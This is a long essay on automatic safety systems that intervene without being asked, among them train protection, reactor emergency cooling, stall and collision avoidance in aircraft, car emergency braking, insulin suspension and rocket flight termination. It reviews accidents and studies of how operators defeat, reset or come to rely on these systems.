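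The public inquiry concluded that the driver believed the signal allowed the train to proceed, because the signal was hard to see and the sun was low and bright. Stanton and Walker, in *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*, point out that the driver had not slowed normally even before the red signal came into view. They think he probably forgot the earlier caution and then thought the last horn was for a nearby speed restriction. They also consider whether he cancelled warnings without properly checking the signals.

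The driver's experience of the route would also have encouraged the mistake. The driver had taken trains out of Paddington only 20 times and had never had to stop at that gantry. On 19 of those journeys the signals there allowed the train to proceed, and on the other the signal changed from red as the train approached. Nobody can now establish which explanation is right, but in all of them pressing a button once removed the only automatic braking between the train and the junction.

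### A brake that drivers cannot cancel

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which the railway fitted nationally by the end of 2003, has no such button. Equipment at a protected signal applies the brakes if a train passes it at red, and sensors before the signal apply them if a train is approaching a red too fast to stop. A driver who has the signaller's permission to pass a red signal can press an override first, but it lasts at most 60 seconds.

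Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) estimated that the risk from trains passing red signals fell by 92 per cent between March 2001 and March 2007, and attributed most of the fall to the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), published by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, credits TPWS with a 60 per cent reduction in the combined risk from red signals, excessive speed and collisions with buffer stops. The two figures cover different risks, so they do not conflict.

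Drivers still pass red signals. RSSB counted 288 cases in 2023/24, 71 of them with a potentially significant or severe risk. The regulator, the ORR, reports that the total rose again the following year while the number of high-risk events stayed fairly stable. The total is a poor measure of how well TPWS works, because TPWS mainly limits how far a train goes after passing the signal. TPWS also covers only about 40 per cent of the network, mostly the places with the highest risk, and Wilson writes in *Taking control* that it does not always stop a train within the safety distance beyond the signal.

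The habit of cancelling also reappeared with TPWS. Drivers could not stop it from braking, but some reset it afterwards and drove on. RAIB's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007) describes a freight driver with 36 years' experience who had never passed a red signal before. Two earlier TPWS activations at Purley had seemed false to the driver, so on 18 August 2006 the driver pressed the override before backing the train into the station. The override had expired by the time the train set off again.

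The driver had stopped too close to the signal to see it, and took the green signal for the next platform as permission to go. TPWS stopped the train 35 metres past the red signal. The driver knew that TPWS had braked the train but thought it was another false activation. He or she cleared the system by removing and reinserting a key, and the train was moving again 52 seconds after passing the red signal. It continued for about a mile before the signaller could stop it. The driver of a passenger train on a conflicting route had seen the danger and stopped in the station.

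Drivers reset TPWS for different reasons. At Newport in May 2006, a driver who had misread a signal did not notice the TPWS light and apparently never considered that TPWS had applied the brakes. At Reading that July, a driver realised that the train had passed a red signal but drove on to reach what seemed a safer place. Only the Purley driver is known to have dismissed the intervention as false.

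RAIB counted 22 such cases nationally since July 2001. Four of the last 50 TPWS interventions at signals (8 per cent) ended this way, but with so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 per cent. RSSB estimated that these resets took away a safety benefit equal to 13 per cent of the remaining risk from passing red signals.

### Undoing what the layer has done

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the protective systems at first worked as designed. When the pumps supplying the steam generators with water stopped, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping. About two minutes later, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency water injection pumps.

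Within a few minutes, the operators had cut the flow back. They were watching the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above water and is used to control pressure in the cooling system. They had been trained not to let it fill completely, and its water level was rising fast, even though the core was losing water. Water was boiling elsewhere in the system and pushing towards the open valve at the top of the tank. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had been signalled to shut. The leak lasted more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

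The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling running. In September 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there had cut back the emergency water for the same reason, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Since two separate crews made the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be their training and instruments than the individuals.

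After Three Mile Island, the American regulator changed the rule for when operators could stop the emergency water. In most cases, they had to wait until the coolant was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point. Operators still relied on a trained rule, but it now depended on a much better sign of whether the core had enough liquid water.

Pilots can physically overpower an automatic intervention. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its speed fell and the control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The aircraft had not yet stalled, and the captain could have recovered by lowering the nose and adding power. Instead the captain pulled the column back, and the aircraft stalled. A device called a stick pusher then moved the column forward to lower the nose, and the captain pulled against it. The pusher activated three times before the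 aircraft crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

Habit may have contributed to the captain's pull. Airline training at the time had pilots recover at the first warning of a stall while losing as little height as possible, which can encourage them to hold the nose up. The captain had also never practised with this aircraft's stick pusher in a simulator. But the US National Transportation Safety Board judged that his pull did not match the training and was more consistent with startle and confusion. The crash is still good evidence that an operator can defeat a correct intervention. Three Mile Island is much better evidence that training can lead an operator to do so.

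### Following the controller instead of the machine

In the Überlingen collision of 1 July 2002, either habit, following the controller or following the collision avoidance system (TCAS), would have been safe if both crews had followed it. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

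The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the TCAS advisory to climb, but the crew kept descending. The controller, who could not see the TCAS advisories, repeated the instruction to descend. The two aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

Pilots spend their careers following controllers' instructions, and most never receive a TCAS instruction that contradicts one. The Tupolev's operating manual also treated controllers' instructions as the more important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The documents the Tupolev crew had trained with, as well as habit, therefore supported their choice to follow the controller.

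A similar conflict had occurred in January 2001, when the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend although TCAS was telling them to climb. They narrowly missed another of the airline's aircraft, and about 100 people on the 747 were injured during the sudden manoeuvre to avoid it. International rules changed only after Überlingen. Since 2003 they have required pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says the opposite, but the European radar recordings show that this does not guarantee a correct response.

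### Pushing against a machine without knowing it

In the 1994 Nagoya crash, which killed 264 of the 271 people on board, the first officer tried to push the nose down while the autopilot used the stabiliser to raise it. The captain told him more than once that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the crew seem not to have realised that the stabiliser had moved almost to its nose-up limit while the first officer was pushing.

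On some airliners, a firm push on the control column disconnects the autopilot, so pushing harder is a natural way to take control. On this A300, it did not do so in go-around mode. The crew of an Interflug A310 had a similar struggle near Moscow in 1991 but recovered. Airbus had since recommended a modification to make the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard enough, but the airline had not yet installed it on the aircraft that crashed at Nagoya. The modification makes a hard push do what pilots expect, which is probably more reliable than training them not to push.

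Anti-lock brakes can cause a milder conflict. When a wheel is about to lock, the system rapidly releases and reapplies the brake, and the driver feels the pedal pulse. The driver should keep pressing hard. Drivers reduce the braking if they pump the pedal, as many older drivers learned to do on slippery roads to stop the wheels from locking, or if they mistake the pulsing for a fault and ease off.

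A 1994 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that more than half of drivers with anti-lock brakes in North Carolina, and more than 40 per cent in Wisconsin, wrongly thought they should pump them. The survey measured what drivers believed, and they may act differently in an emergency. Kahane and Dang, of the US road safety agency, found in 2009 that anti-lock brakes reduced cars' involvement in crashes of all kinds by about 6 per cent but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Wrong use of the pedal may explain some of this disappointing result. Some drivers may also have swerved off the road because they could still steer while braking hard.

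### Habits that the layer creates

Operators can also come to rely on an automatic layer. In one situation that McLeod and colleagues drew up from discussions with drivers, an AWS magnet is missing, and the driver brakes late because the expected horn doesn't sound. The driver has come to use the horn as the cue to act, although its designers meant it as a backup to the signal.

An operator who relies on a layer also needs to know when it is off, and may not check. In 1997, a high-speed train running with its AWS isolated was involved in a crash at Southall that killed seven people and injured 139, according to Rail Engineer. At Greenford, in west London, in 2014, TPWS switched itself off while the driver was preparing the train. A flashing light in the cab indicated this, but the driver set off anyway and passed two red signals (RAIB, 2014). The Greenford incident shows that a warning light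 may not be enough to keep a train from leaving without protection, though neither case shows how much the driver was relying on the equipment.

People may also take more risks when they feel protected. Auto-GCAS, the ground collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft, displays two arrows that move toward each other as the aircraft gets closer to an automatic recovery. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, warn that pilots could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can fly. Their study did not measure whether pilots do this.

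There is more direct evidence that people lose skills they no longer use, although some skills last better than others. Casner, Geven and two colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the skills a pilot needs to judge whether an automatic intervention is right: keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

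Doctors may lose skills in the same way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use the AI, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

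When a person has to step in suddenly, the rise in mental load can be a problem as well as any lack of skill. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2024* notes that staff in several accidents struggled to move quickly from a low mental load to a demanding safety task, and it raises this in connection with further automation on the railway. As machines do more, people will have to make that change more often.

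Finally, operators may get used to switching a layer off. Niedober, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that nuisance warnings lead pilots to turn off terrain warning systems. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) describes how switching a layer off can remove more protection than the operator intends. On 7 March 2015, AWS began to brake a steam train at a speed restriction. The rules required the crew to stop and call the signaller, but they instead opened a valve that isolated AWS when the train had slowed by only about 8 mph.

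The same valve also disabled TPWS. The driver then missed a caution signal, passed the next signal at red and stopped across the junction. A passenger train had gone through the junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the red signal. RAIB found that isolating AWS had almost certainly become accepted practice among some crews on the locomotive. Drivers could not always hear or see the AWS warnings, so the brakes could come on unexpectedly, and crews were anxious to avoid delays. The operating company also had a weak safety culture. A separate control for each layer would at least have let crews isolate AWS without disabling TPWS.

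### Designing for the habits people have

The developers of Auto-GCAS tried to make it intervene much as a pilot would. In test flights, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues explain that, based on these limits, an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up could still avoid the ground.

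The engineers built the system around that limit. It rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g, the manoeuvre pilots learn in training. The 1.5 seconds also has to allow for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the prediction. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft travels 375 metres in that time. With less accurate equipment, the designers would have to either start the recovery earlier, which would annoy pilots, or accept a higher risk of hitting the ground.

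Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The main reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the familiar manoeuvre and the arrows that showed when it was about to act. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that pilots say the system does not act sooner than they would. Asked for the highest level of automation they would accept for the system, 65 per cent of the pilots chose level 7 on Sheridan's scale, at which the machine acts and then informs the person.

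These interviews explain why pilots might leave such a system switched on, and the system has since saved pilots in service. But the pilots interviewed had flown it in tests, and many had worked with it for years, so they probably viewed it more favourably than an ordinary squadron would. Interviews also can't show whether pilots would resist the controls in a real emergency. The test flights are stronger evidence because they measured when pilots actually pulled up.

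Matching the operator's usual response would not have helped at Three Mile Island, because that response was wrong. When the habit is wrong, training has to change it, and training works better if operators experience the intervention as well as read about it. Lyons and colleagues found that seeing the system in action was important to the test pilots' trust. After Colgan 3407, the US aviation regulator required airline pilots to practise full stalls and stick pusher activations in simulators, under a 2013 rule that took effect in 2019. Simulator sessions should vary, because rehearsing one version of an emergency may not prepare pilots for another, as the study of surprised Boeing 747 pilots showed.

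The rail industry also tried to reduce the needless TPWS interventions that made drivers doubt the system. RAIB reports that Network Rail, which owns the track, applied to remove about 40 per cent of the equipment at permanent speed restrictions. It also raised the trigger speed at buffer stops so that the brakes would no longer activate when a train's speedometer showed 10 mph. Drivers had been reluctant to report such activations because each one required a call to the signaller and a written report, and RSSB estimated that only about a third were reported correctly. A 2005 rule change reduced the reporting.

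The other changes concerned the cab. The same flashing light could mean either AWS or TPWS had applied the brakes, and on older trains it was often outside the driver's main field of view. RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research* was a project, completed in 2009, to develop panels that would help drivers tell the two apart. RAIB also recommended that drivers be prevented from resetting TPWS with the key the Purley driver used. A clearer light helps a driver who has misunderstood the braking, but it would have helped the Purley driver less, because he knew TPWS had intervened and did not believe it.

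Removing an operator's ability to cancel an intervention is safer on a train than on an aircraft. If TPWS stops a train needlessly, it usually causes a delay. A faulty sensor can make a stick pusher force the nose down close to the ground, so the pilot must be able to overpower it. But the pilot can then also overpower it when it activates correctly, as the captain of Colgan 3407 did.

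## What is the record of systems that already act unasked?

Several kinds of systems that act unasked have been in service for years: fighter aircraft that pull up, cars that brake, insulin pumps that stop delivery and rockets that destroy themselves. They typically act when the person in charge is unconscious, inattentive, asleep or too far away to help. The quality of the evidence ranges from randomised trials for the pumps to a handful of incidents for the rockets.

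### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who pulled more than 8 g in a turn in an F-16 and lost consciousness. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright, pulled up at 5 g and levelled off.

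The system determines when to act by comparing a digital map of the terrain with the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the developers based the trigger on time to impact instead of altitude because, in a fast, steep dive, a recovery that starts at a fixed altitude may come too late. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second and pulling up at 5 g loses about 6 metres of height from a 5-degree descent and about 450 metres from a 45-degree dive. A fixed minimum altitude high enough for the dive would make low flying impossible.

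The Air Force ranks its requirements for the system:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control or the pilot in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without setting it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last in the ranking because pilots can switch the system off, as Lyons and colleagues note, and it then prevents nothing. The system also waits until the last moment because of this ranking. An earlier recovery would leave more room for error, but it would interrupt manoeuvres that the pilot was about to complete safely. The designers accepted that some crashes would still happen, and aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds that had occurred in the past.

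Niedober and colleagues report that a Defense Department review in 2005–06 found the rate of these crashes unchanged despite numerous ground warning systems. An earlier analysis had led the Air Force to halt the programme. When Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, re-examined that analysis in 2003, he found that it listed accidents without the number of hours flown. Once he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

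By autumn 2010, the test programme had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries, or fly-ups, over 103 flights without a failure. If the fly-ups were independent, the failure rate would be below about one in 560 with 95 per cent confidence. They were probably not fully independent, since many took place on the same flight and test pilots set them up on purpose. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works once it starts, but provide little evidence of how often it would start needlessly in a squadron.

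The Air Force introduced the system on F-16s in 2014. An older page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* raises that to 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli subsidiary said it had saved at least that many, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Pilots presumably outnumber aircraft because some F-16s have two seats. None of these tallies includes needless fly-ups, so the main evidence that they are rare is still test pilots' comments about the system.

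Israel is about to install Auto GCAS on its F-16s, and the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### The same idea in light aircraft

Far more people die in private flying than in fighter training, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has paid for research on ground-collision avoidance in light aircraft. Two of the resulting reports, both on NASA software, seem to conflict on how often it would act needlessly.

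*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) covers 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The Auto GCAS software acted through a commercially available autopilot and avoided the ground when the team recreated real crashes. It rarely activated needlessly in cruise, in low flight at 500 feet or around airports. The team also found critical deficiencies in the software.

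These flights are too few to show that the system meets the report's proposed goal of at most one needless activation per 1,000 hours in cruise above mountains. Even if the system had never activated needlessly in 61.3 hours, the true rate could have been as high as one every 20 hours.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, analysed much more flying, although the software never controlled any of it. They took the positions that Cessna 172s had broadcast near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles, estimated details such as bank angle, and ran the software on that data to see when it would have taken over. The four months of data covered 8,241 flights and 3,377 hours. The software would have taken over 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, and at least once on about 34 per cent of the flights.

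Most of these came near runways. A landing aircraft flies towards the ground on purpose, so the software ignores threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. The researchers tested this rule on one month of flights.

| March 2021, 2,318 flights | Without the runway rule | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with at least one activation | 60% | 34% |
| Flights with five or more | 7% | 4% |
| Total activations | 3,482 | 1,819 |

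Many of the remaining activations happened just outside a rectangle, often while pilots practised landing and taking off again without stopping. Errors in the recorded position could also make an aircraft appear to be beside the runway it was using. A few activations were arguably right, such as when a pilot practised an emergency landing away from any runway, and under 1 per cent of the flights processed contained false altitude readings. Correcting for these cases would not come close to changing the overall result. A sudden automatic climb during a landing could itself be dangerous.

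The two reports covered different versions of the software, and test pilots on a planned campaign fly differently from students flying repeated circuits around an airport. I expect the larger study to be the better guide to ordinary use, although its exact rate is uncertain because the bank angles were estimated.

Hook and colleagues also simulated more than 60,000 random situations, and the software avoided the ground in 98.45 per cent of those that required a recovery. Many of the failures happened close to the aircraft's minimum flying speed in very mountainous terrain. Most recoveries began with a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the ground, so the software was acting earlier than it had to. This helps to explain both the high protection rate and the needless activations.

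LeClair and colleagues propose that the system should take over only when it is more likely to avoid the ground than an average pilot with the same time left (r > q in the earlier notation). They judge that acting 4 to 10 seconds before the last chance to avoid the ground is acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot, compared with 1.5 seconds in a fighter. A light aircraft's autopilot pulls up more gently, but the flight tests suggest that it can still keep needless activations low by choosing between several escape routes.

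### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a camera, radar or both to track what is ahead. If a collision seems likely, the car usually warns the driver first. If the driver does not respond, or brakes too weakly, the car brakes or adds to the driver's braking.

Waiting until the last moment works better at low speed than at high speed. Suppose a car can brake at 9 metres per second squared, and a driver can avoid an obstacle by moving 2 metres sideways with an acceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

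| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 5.6 m | 7.6 m |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 21 m |

At 36 km/h, it is too late for the driver to swerve by the time the car has to brake, so braking takes away no safe option. At 100 km/h, the car has to brake while the driver still has more than 20 metres to change lanes. If the driver was planning to do that, the braking is unnecessary. Engineers can make the car brake later, but it will then hit the obstacle at a higher speed if the driver doesn't change lanes.

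Jessica Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found in 2017 that a collision warning alone cut the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front by 27 per cent, while a warning combined with automatic braking cut it by 50 per cent. Inagaki and Sheridan's model predicts this ordering. A later study from the same institute found little difference for trucks, with warnings cutting their rear-end crashes by 44 per cent and automatic braking by 41 per cent. Professional drivers may respond better to a warning, though the two groups of trucks could also have differed in other ways.

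One of the largest studies of automatic braking comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety agency, NHTSA. Its 2025 analysis linked data on about 98 million vehicles to 21 million police-reported crashes. Automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023, so the technology seems to be improving. Systems that also detect pedestrians cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent. Cicchino earlier found a 27 per cent reduction in pedestrian crashes, but no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night.

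Researchers rarely know how far each car was driven, so studies of this kind often use a second type of crash as a substitute for distance. They might compare how often a car hits the vehicle in front with how often it is hit from behind, assuming that automatic braking affects only the first. If cars without the system have 100 crashes of each type, and cars with it have 50 of the first and 100 of the second, the reduction in the first type is 50 per cent.

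If the assumption fails, the technology can look more effective than it is. Suppose needless braking caused ten extra crashes from behind. The second group would then have 50 and 110, and the method would give a reduction of about 55 per cent, although the true benefit, counting those ten crashes, would be less than 50 per cent. An error of this size would not overturn the main finding, but the method is badly suited to detecting harm from false activations.

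Complaints are the main public evidence on unneeded automatic braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that the cars had braked with nothing in the way, and in 2024 it widened the investigation to nearly three million. Also in February 2022, it began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, though many of these involved driver assistance that was already controlling the car's speed. When each investigation opened, fewer than one owner in 1,000 had complained. These counts can't be turned into a rate per mile, because many drivers never report an incident and some misunderstand what the car did.

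In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard that requires automatic braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and must brake when a collision is imminent at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. The agency expects the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. The standard also includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if the system adds more than 0.25 g of braking.

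Two scenarios cover few of the things a car might mistake for an obstacle. Manufacturers object to the standard because they say avoiding all contact from 62 mph will force cars to brake earlier than drivers expect, which could cause rear-end crashes. The stopping distances above give this argument some support, but they do not show how common such crashes would be. The carmakers' trade association challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025.

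### Pumps that stop giving insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose, and many wear a pump that delivers it continuously. Too much insulin pushes glucose too low, which can cause confusion, seizures and occasionally death. A sensor under the skin can sound an alarm, but at night the wearer may sleep through it.

Buckingham and colleagues found in 2005 that children and teenagers woke for only 29 per cent of individual alarms. Repeating the alarm helped, but in about a third of episodes they slept through all of them. Low glucose normally triggers a release of adrenaline, which warns people by making them sweat and feel their heart pounding, but Jones and colleagues showed in 1998 that this response is smaller during sleep.

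A machine usually has time to act before low glucose causes a seizure. In 2008, Buckingham's group described four patients who had a seizure at night while wearing a glucose sensor. Their glucose had been low for 2.25 to 4 hours beforehand.

The first pumps of this kind stopped insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell to a set limit, such as 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Glucose could still keep falling, because insulin already in the body works for hours. Later pumps therefore act on a prediction. One widely used design stops delivery if it predicts that glucose will drop below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes, and restarts when glucose begins to rise. If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, that pump stops at 110 mg/dL, 40 minutes before a pump that stops at 70.

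In 2013, Bergenstal and colleagues published a three-month randomised trial of the earlier type. All 247 participants had a pump and a sensor, and about half also had automatic suspension. That group had 32 per cent fewer night-time lows per week. Their average glucose did not get worse, and none of them had a severe low, compared with four in the other group. Four severe lows are too few to show much by themselves, but the fall in night-time lows is clear.

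In 2014, Maahs and colleagues tested suspension based on a prediction with an even better design. They switched the system on or off at random each night for 45 people, so each person served as their own comparison. Glucose fell to 60 mg/dL or below on 21 per cent of nights with the system on and 33 per cent with it off. Lows of more than two hours, which matter most for seizures, fell by 74 per cent. But morning glucose was above 180 mg/dL after 27 per cent of nights with the system on, compared with 21 per cent with it off.

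Bosi and colleagues found a larger effect in 2019 among 153 adults prone to low blood sugar. Those whose pumps suspended insulin when they predicted a low had 1.1 serious dips a week, compared with 4.1 in the comparison group. But the comparison group had no continuous sensor, so the trial measured the combined effect of the sensor and the automatic suspension.

Needless suspensions are common enough to matter. Sleeping on the sensor can press fluid away from it and produce a falsely low reading. With a predictive pump, nobody can tell afterwards whether a particular low would have happened, because the suspension changed the outcome. Sherr and colleagues therefore measured the effect of a needless suspension by stopping the pump for two hours on randomly chosen nights, even though glucose was not low. The next morning, glucose averaged about 190 mg/dL instead of about 160, with little difference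 in ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. That is unwelcome but far less dangerous than a long low. The result would not hold for a pump that stayed off all night.

### Rockets that end their own flight

A rocket that veers off course carries tonnes of fuel towards whatever lies below. For decades, the US relied on range-safety officers, who watched tracking data and could send a radio command to destroy the rocket. They judged mainly by the predicted impact point, where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. Late in the climb, this point can move tens of kilometres in a second, so a short delay in deciding can put another island or coastline at risk.

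An autonomous flight termination system uses onboard computers to decide whether to end a rocket's flight. The computers take position and speed from the system's own navigation sensors and compare them with limits that people set and approved before launch. If the rocket breaks a limit, the system shuts down the engines or fires charges to break up the rocket, without giving anyone a chance to veto the action.

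SpaceX ran the system alongside human control on earlier flights, then relied on it for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. Rocket Lab switched to it in December 2019. On the company's first launch, in May 2017, range-safety officers had destroyed a healthy rocket because a contractor set up ground equipment wrongly and they lost the tracking data sent by radio, a link that an onboard system does not need.

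A system that automatically destroys a rocket needs correct limits. In March 2024, the first Kairos rocket from the Japanese company Space One destroyed itself about five seconds after lift-off. The company later found no fault in the rocket. Its solid-fuel motor had produced slightly less thrust than predicted, and the safety limits were based on that prediction. This was a nuisance activation in the strict sense, since the system worked as designed. The second Kairos did lose control that December, and the same kind of system ended the flight.

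An automatic system may correctly decide to destroy a rocket and still fail to do so promptly, as happened on the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023. The rocket began to tumble and its flight termination system fired its charges as intended, but the vehicle held together for about 40 more seconds. SpaceX then strengthened the system, and on the second flight it broke up the upper stage after the engines had shut down early.

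Starship's seventh flight, in January 2025, is the best argument for letting an onboard system decide when to destroy the vehicle. SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage, which broke up about three minutes later, after its own safety system had triggered. An officer on the ground would have had no data from the vehicle during that time. Debris still fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and aircraft had to divert.

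It is hard to measure how much safer autonomous termination has made launches, because the record under human officers was already very good, with no deaths among the American public from a licensed launch. The measurable benefits of autonomous termination are lower costs and more frequent launches. Needless terminations are also rare, but even 300 launches without one would be compatible with a rate of one in 100.

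### Counting saves without a control group

Calling a flight an Auto-GCAS save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have died, which can be difficult. The instructor in the student's case did not know at first whether the system or the student had pulled the aircraft up, and found out only from the cockpit recording. Lockheed Martin, describing what appears to be the same flight, adds that the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. With so little time left, the student would very probably have died without the system, but other saves may be less certain.

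Pilots who black out sometimes recover without Auto-GCAS. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot blacked out in a hard turn in an F-16 that lacked the system and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026). Another pilot kept calling over the radio, and the unconscious pilot woke and recovered. If the aircraft had carried Auto-GCAS and fallen somewhat further before the pilot woke, the incident might have been counted as a save. Blackouts are also much more common than saves. The US Air Force's safety centre told Popular Science that there were 12 blackouts in the 2019 financial year alone, nearly as many as the number of pilots saved in 12 years.

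Comparing the crash rates of aircraft with and without Auto-GCAS does not easily show how much the system helps. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, Taiwan's older F-16s lack it because their analogue flight controls make it difficult to install. Those aircraft also differ from newer American ones in age, equipment, training and terrain, any of which could change the crash rate. One of the Taiwanese F-16s disappeared in January 2026, prompting immediate calls to speed up installation. But its pilot had reported a failed mission computer, and a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto-GCAS depends on that computer, so the system might not have worked on that flight.

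Even the share of aircraft losses caused by flying into the ground is unclear. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) puts it at 26 per cent, whereas AFRL puts it at roughly half for the F-16, though they may be counting different aircraft or years. Both attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes, so the case for the system is stronger for saving pilots than for saving aircraft. A better test would compare these crashes per 100,000 flying hours before and after installation, as Mapes's work with flying hours would suggest, and report needless fly-ups over the same hours.

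I still think the fighter record is convincing, because the mechanism is well understood, the tests were extensive and some of the saves are hard to explain any other way. The evidence for insulin pumps is stronger, since researchers chose the protected nights at random. The evidence for automatic braking falls between the two, because the dataset is enormous but people chose which cars to buy, so drivers with the system may differ from those without it.

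The successful systems respond to something they can measure and take an action that engineers worked out in advance. They differ in how they keep mistakes tolerable. Auto-GCAS waits until almost no pilot would still be flying that way on purpose, which makes p, the chance that the hazard is real, very high. The insulin pump acts on much weaker evidence, but C, the harm from acting wrongly, is a raised glucose level in the morning. The light-aircraft software had neither advantage near a runway, where a normal landing resembled a crash and a needless climb could be dangerous.

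## When does the automatic action itself do the harm?

Most needless interventions by the systems already in service have done little damage, though sudden braking for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash. In some accidents, the automatic action made a manageable situation much worse because the software acted on a false reading, put the machine in the wrong safe state, or disconnected something that other equipment needed.

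### One faulty sensor

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, whose engines are larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, the engines tend to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted without an instruction from the pilots, although it was part of the ordinary flight controls and so not strictly a protective layer.

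The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On flight 610, that sensor read 21 degrees too high. According to a presentation from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF (2020), the error came from an overhaul of the sensor, and tests after the overhaul did not detect it. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down.

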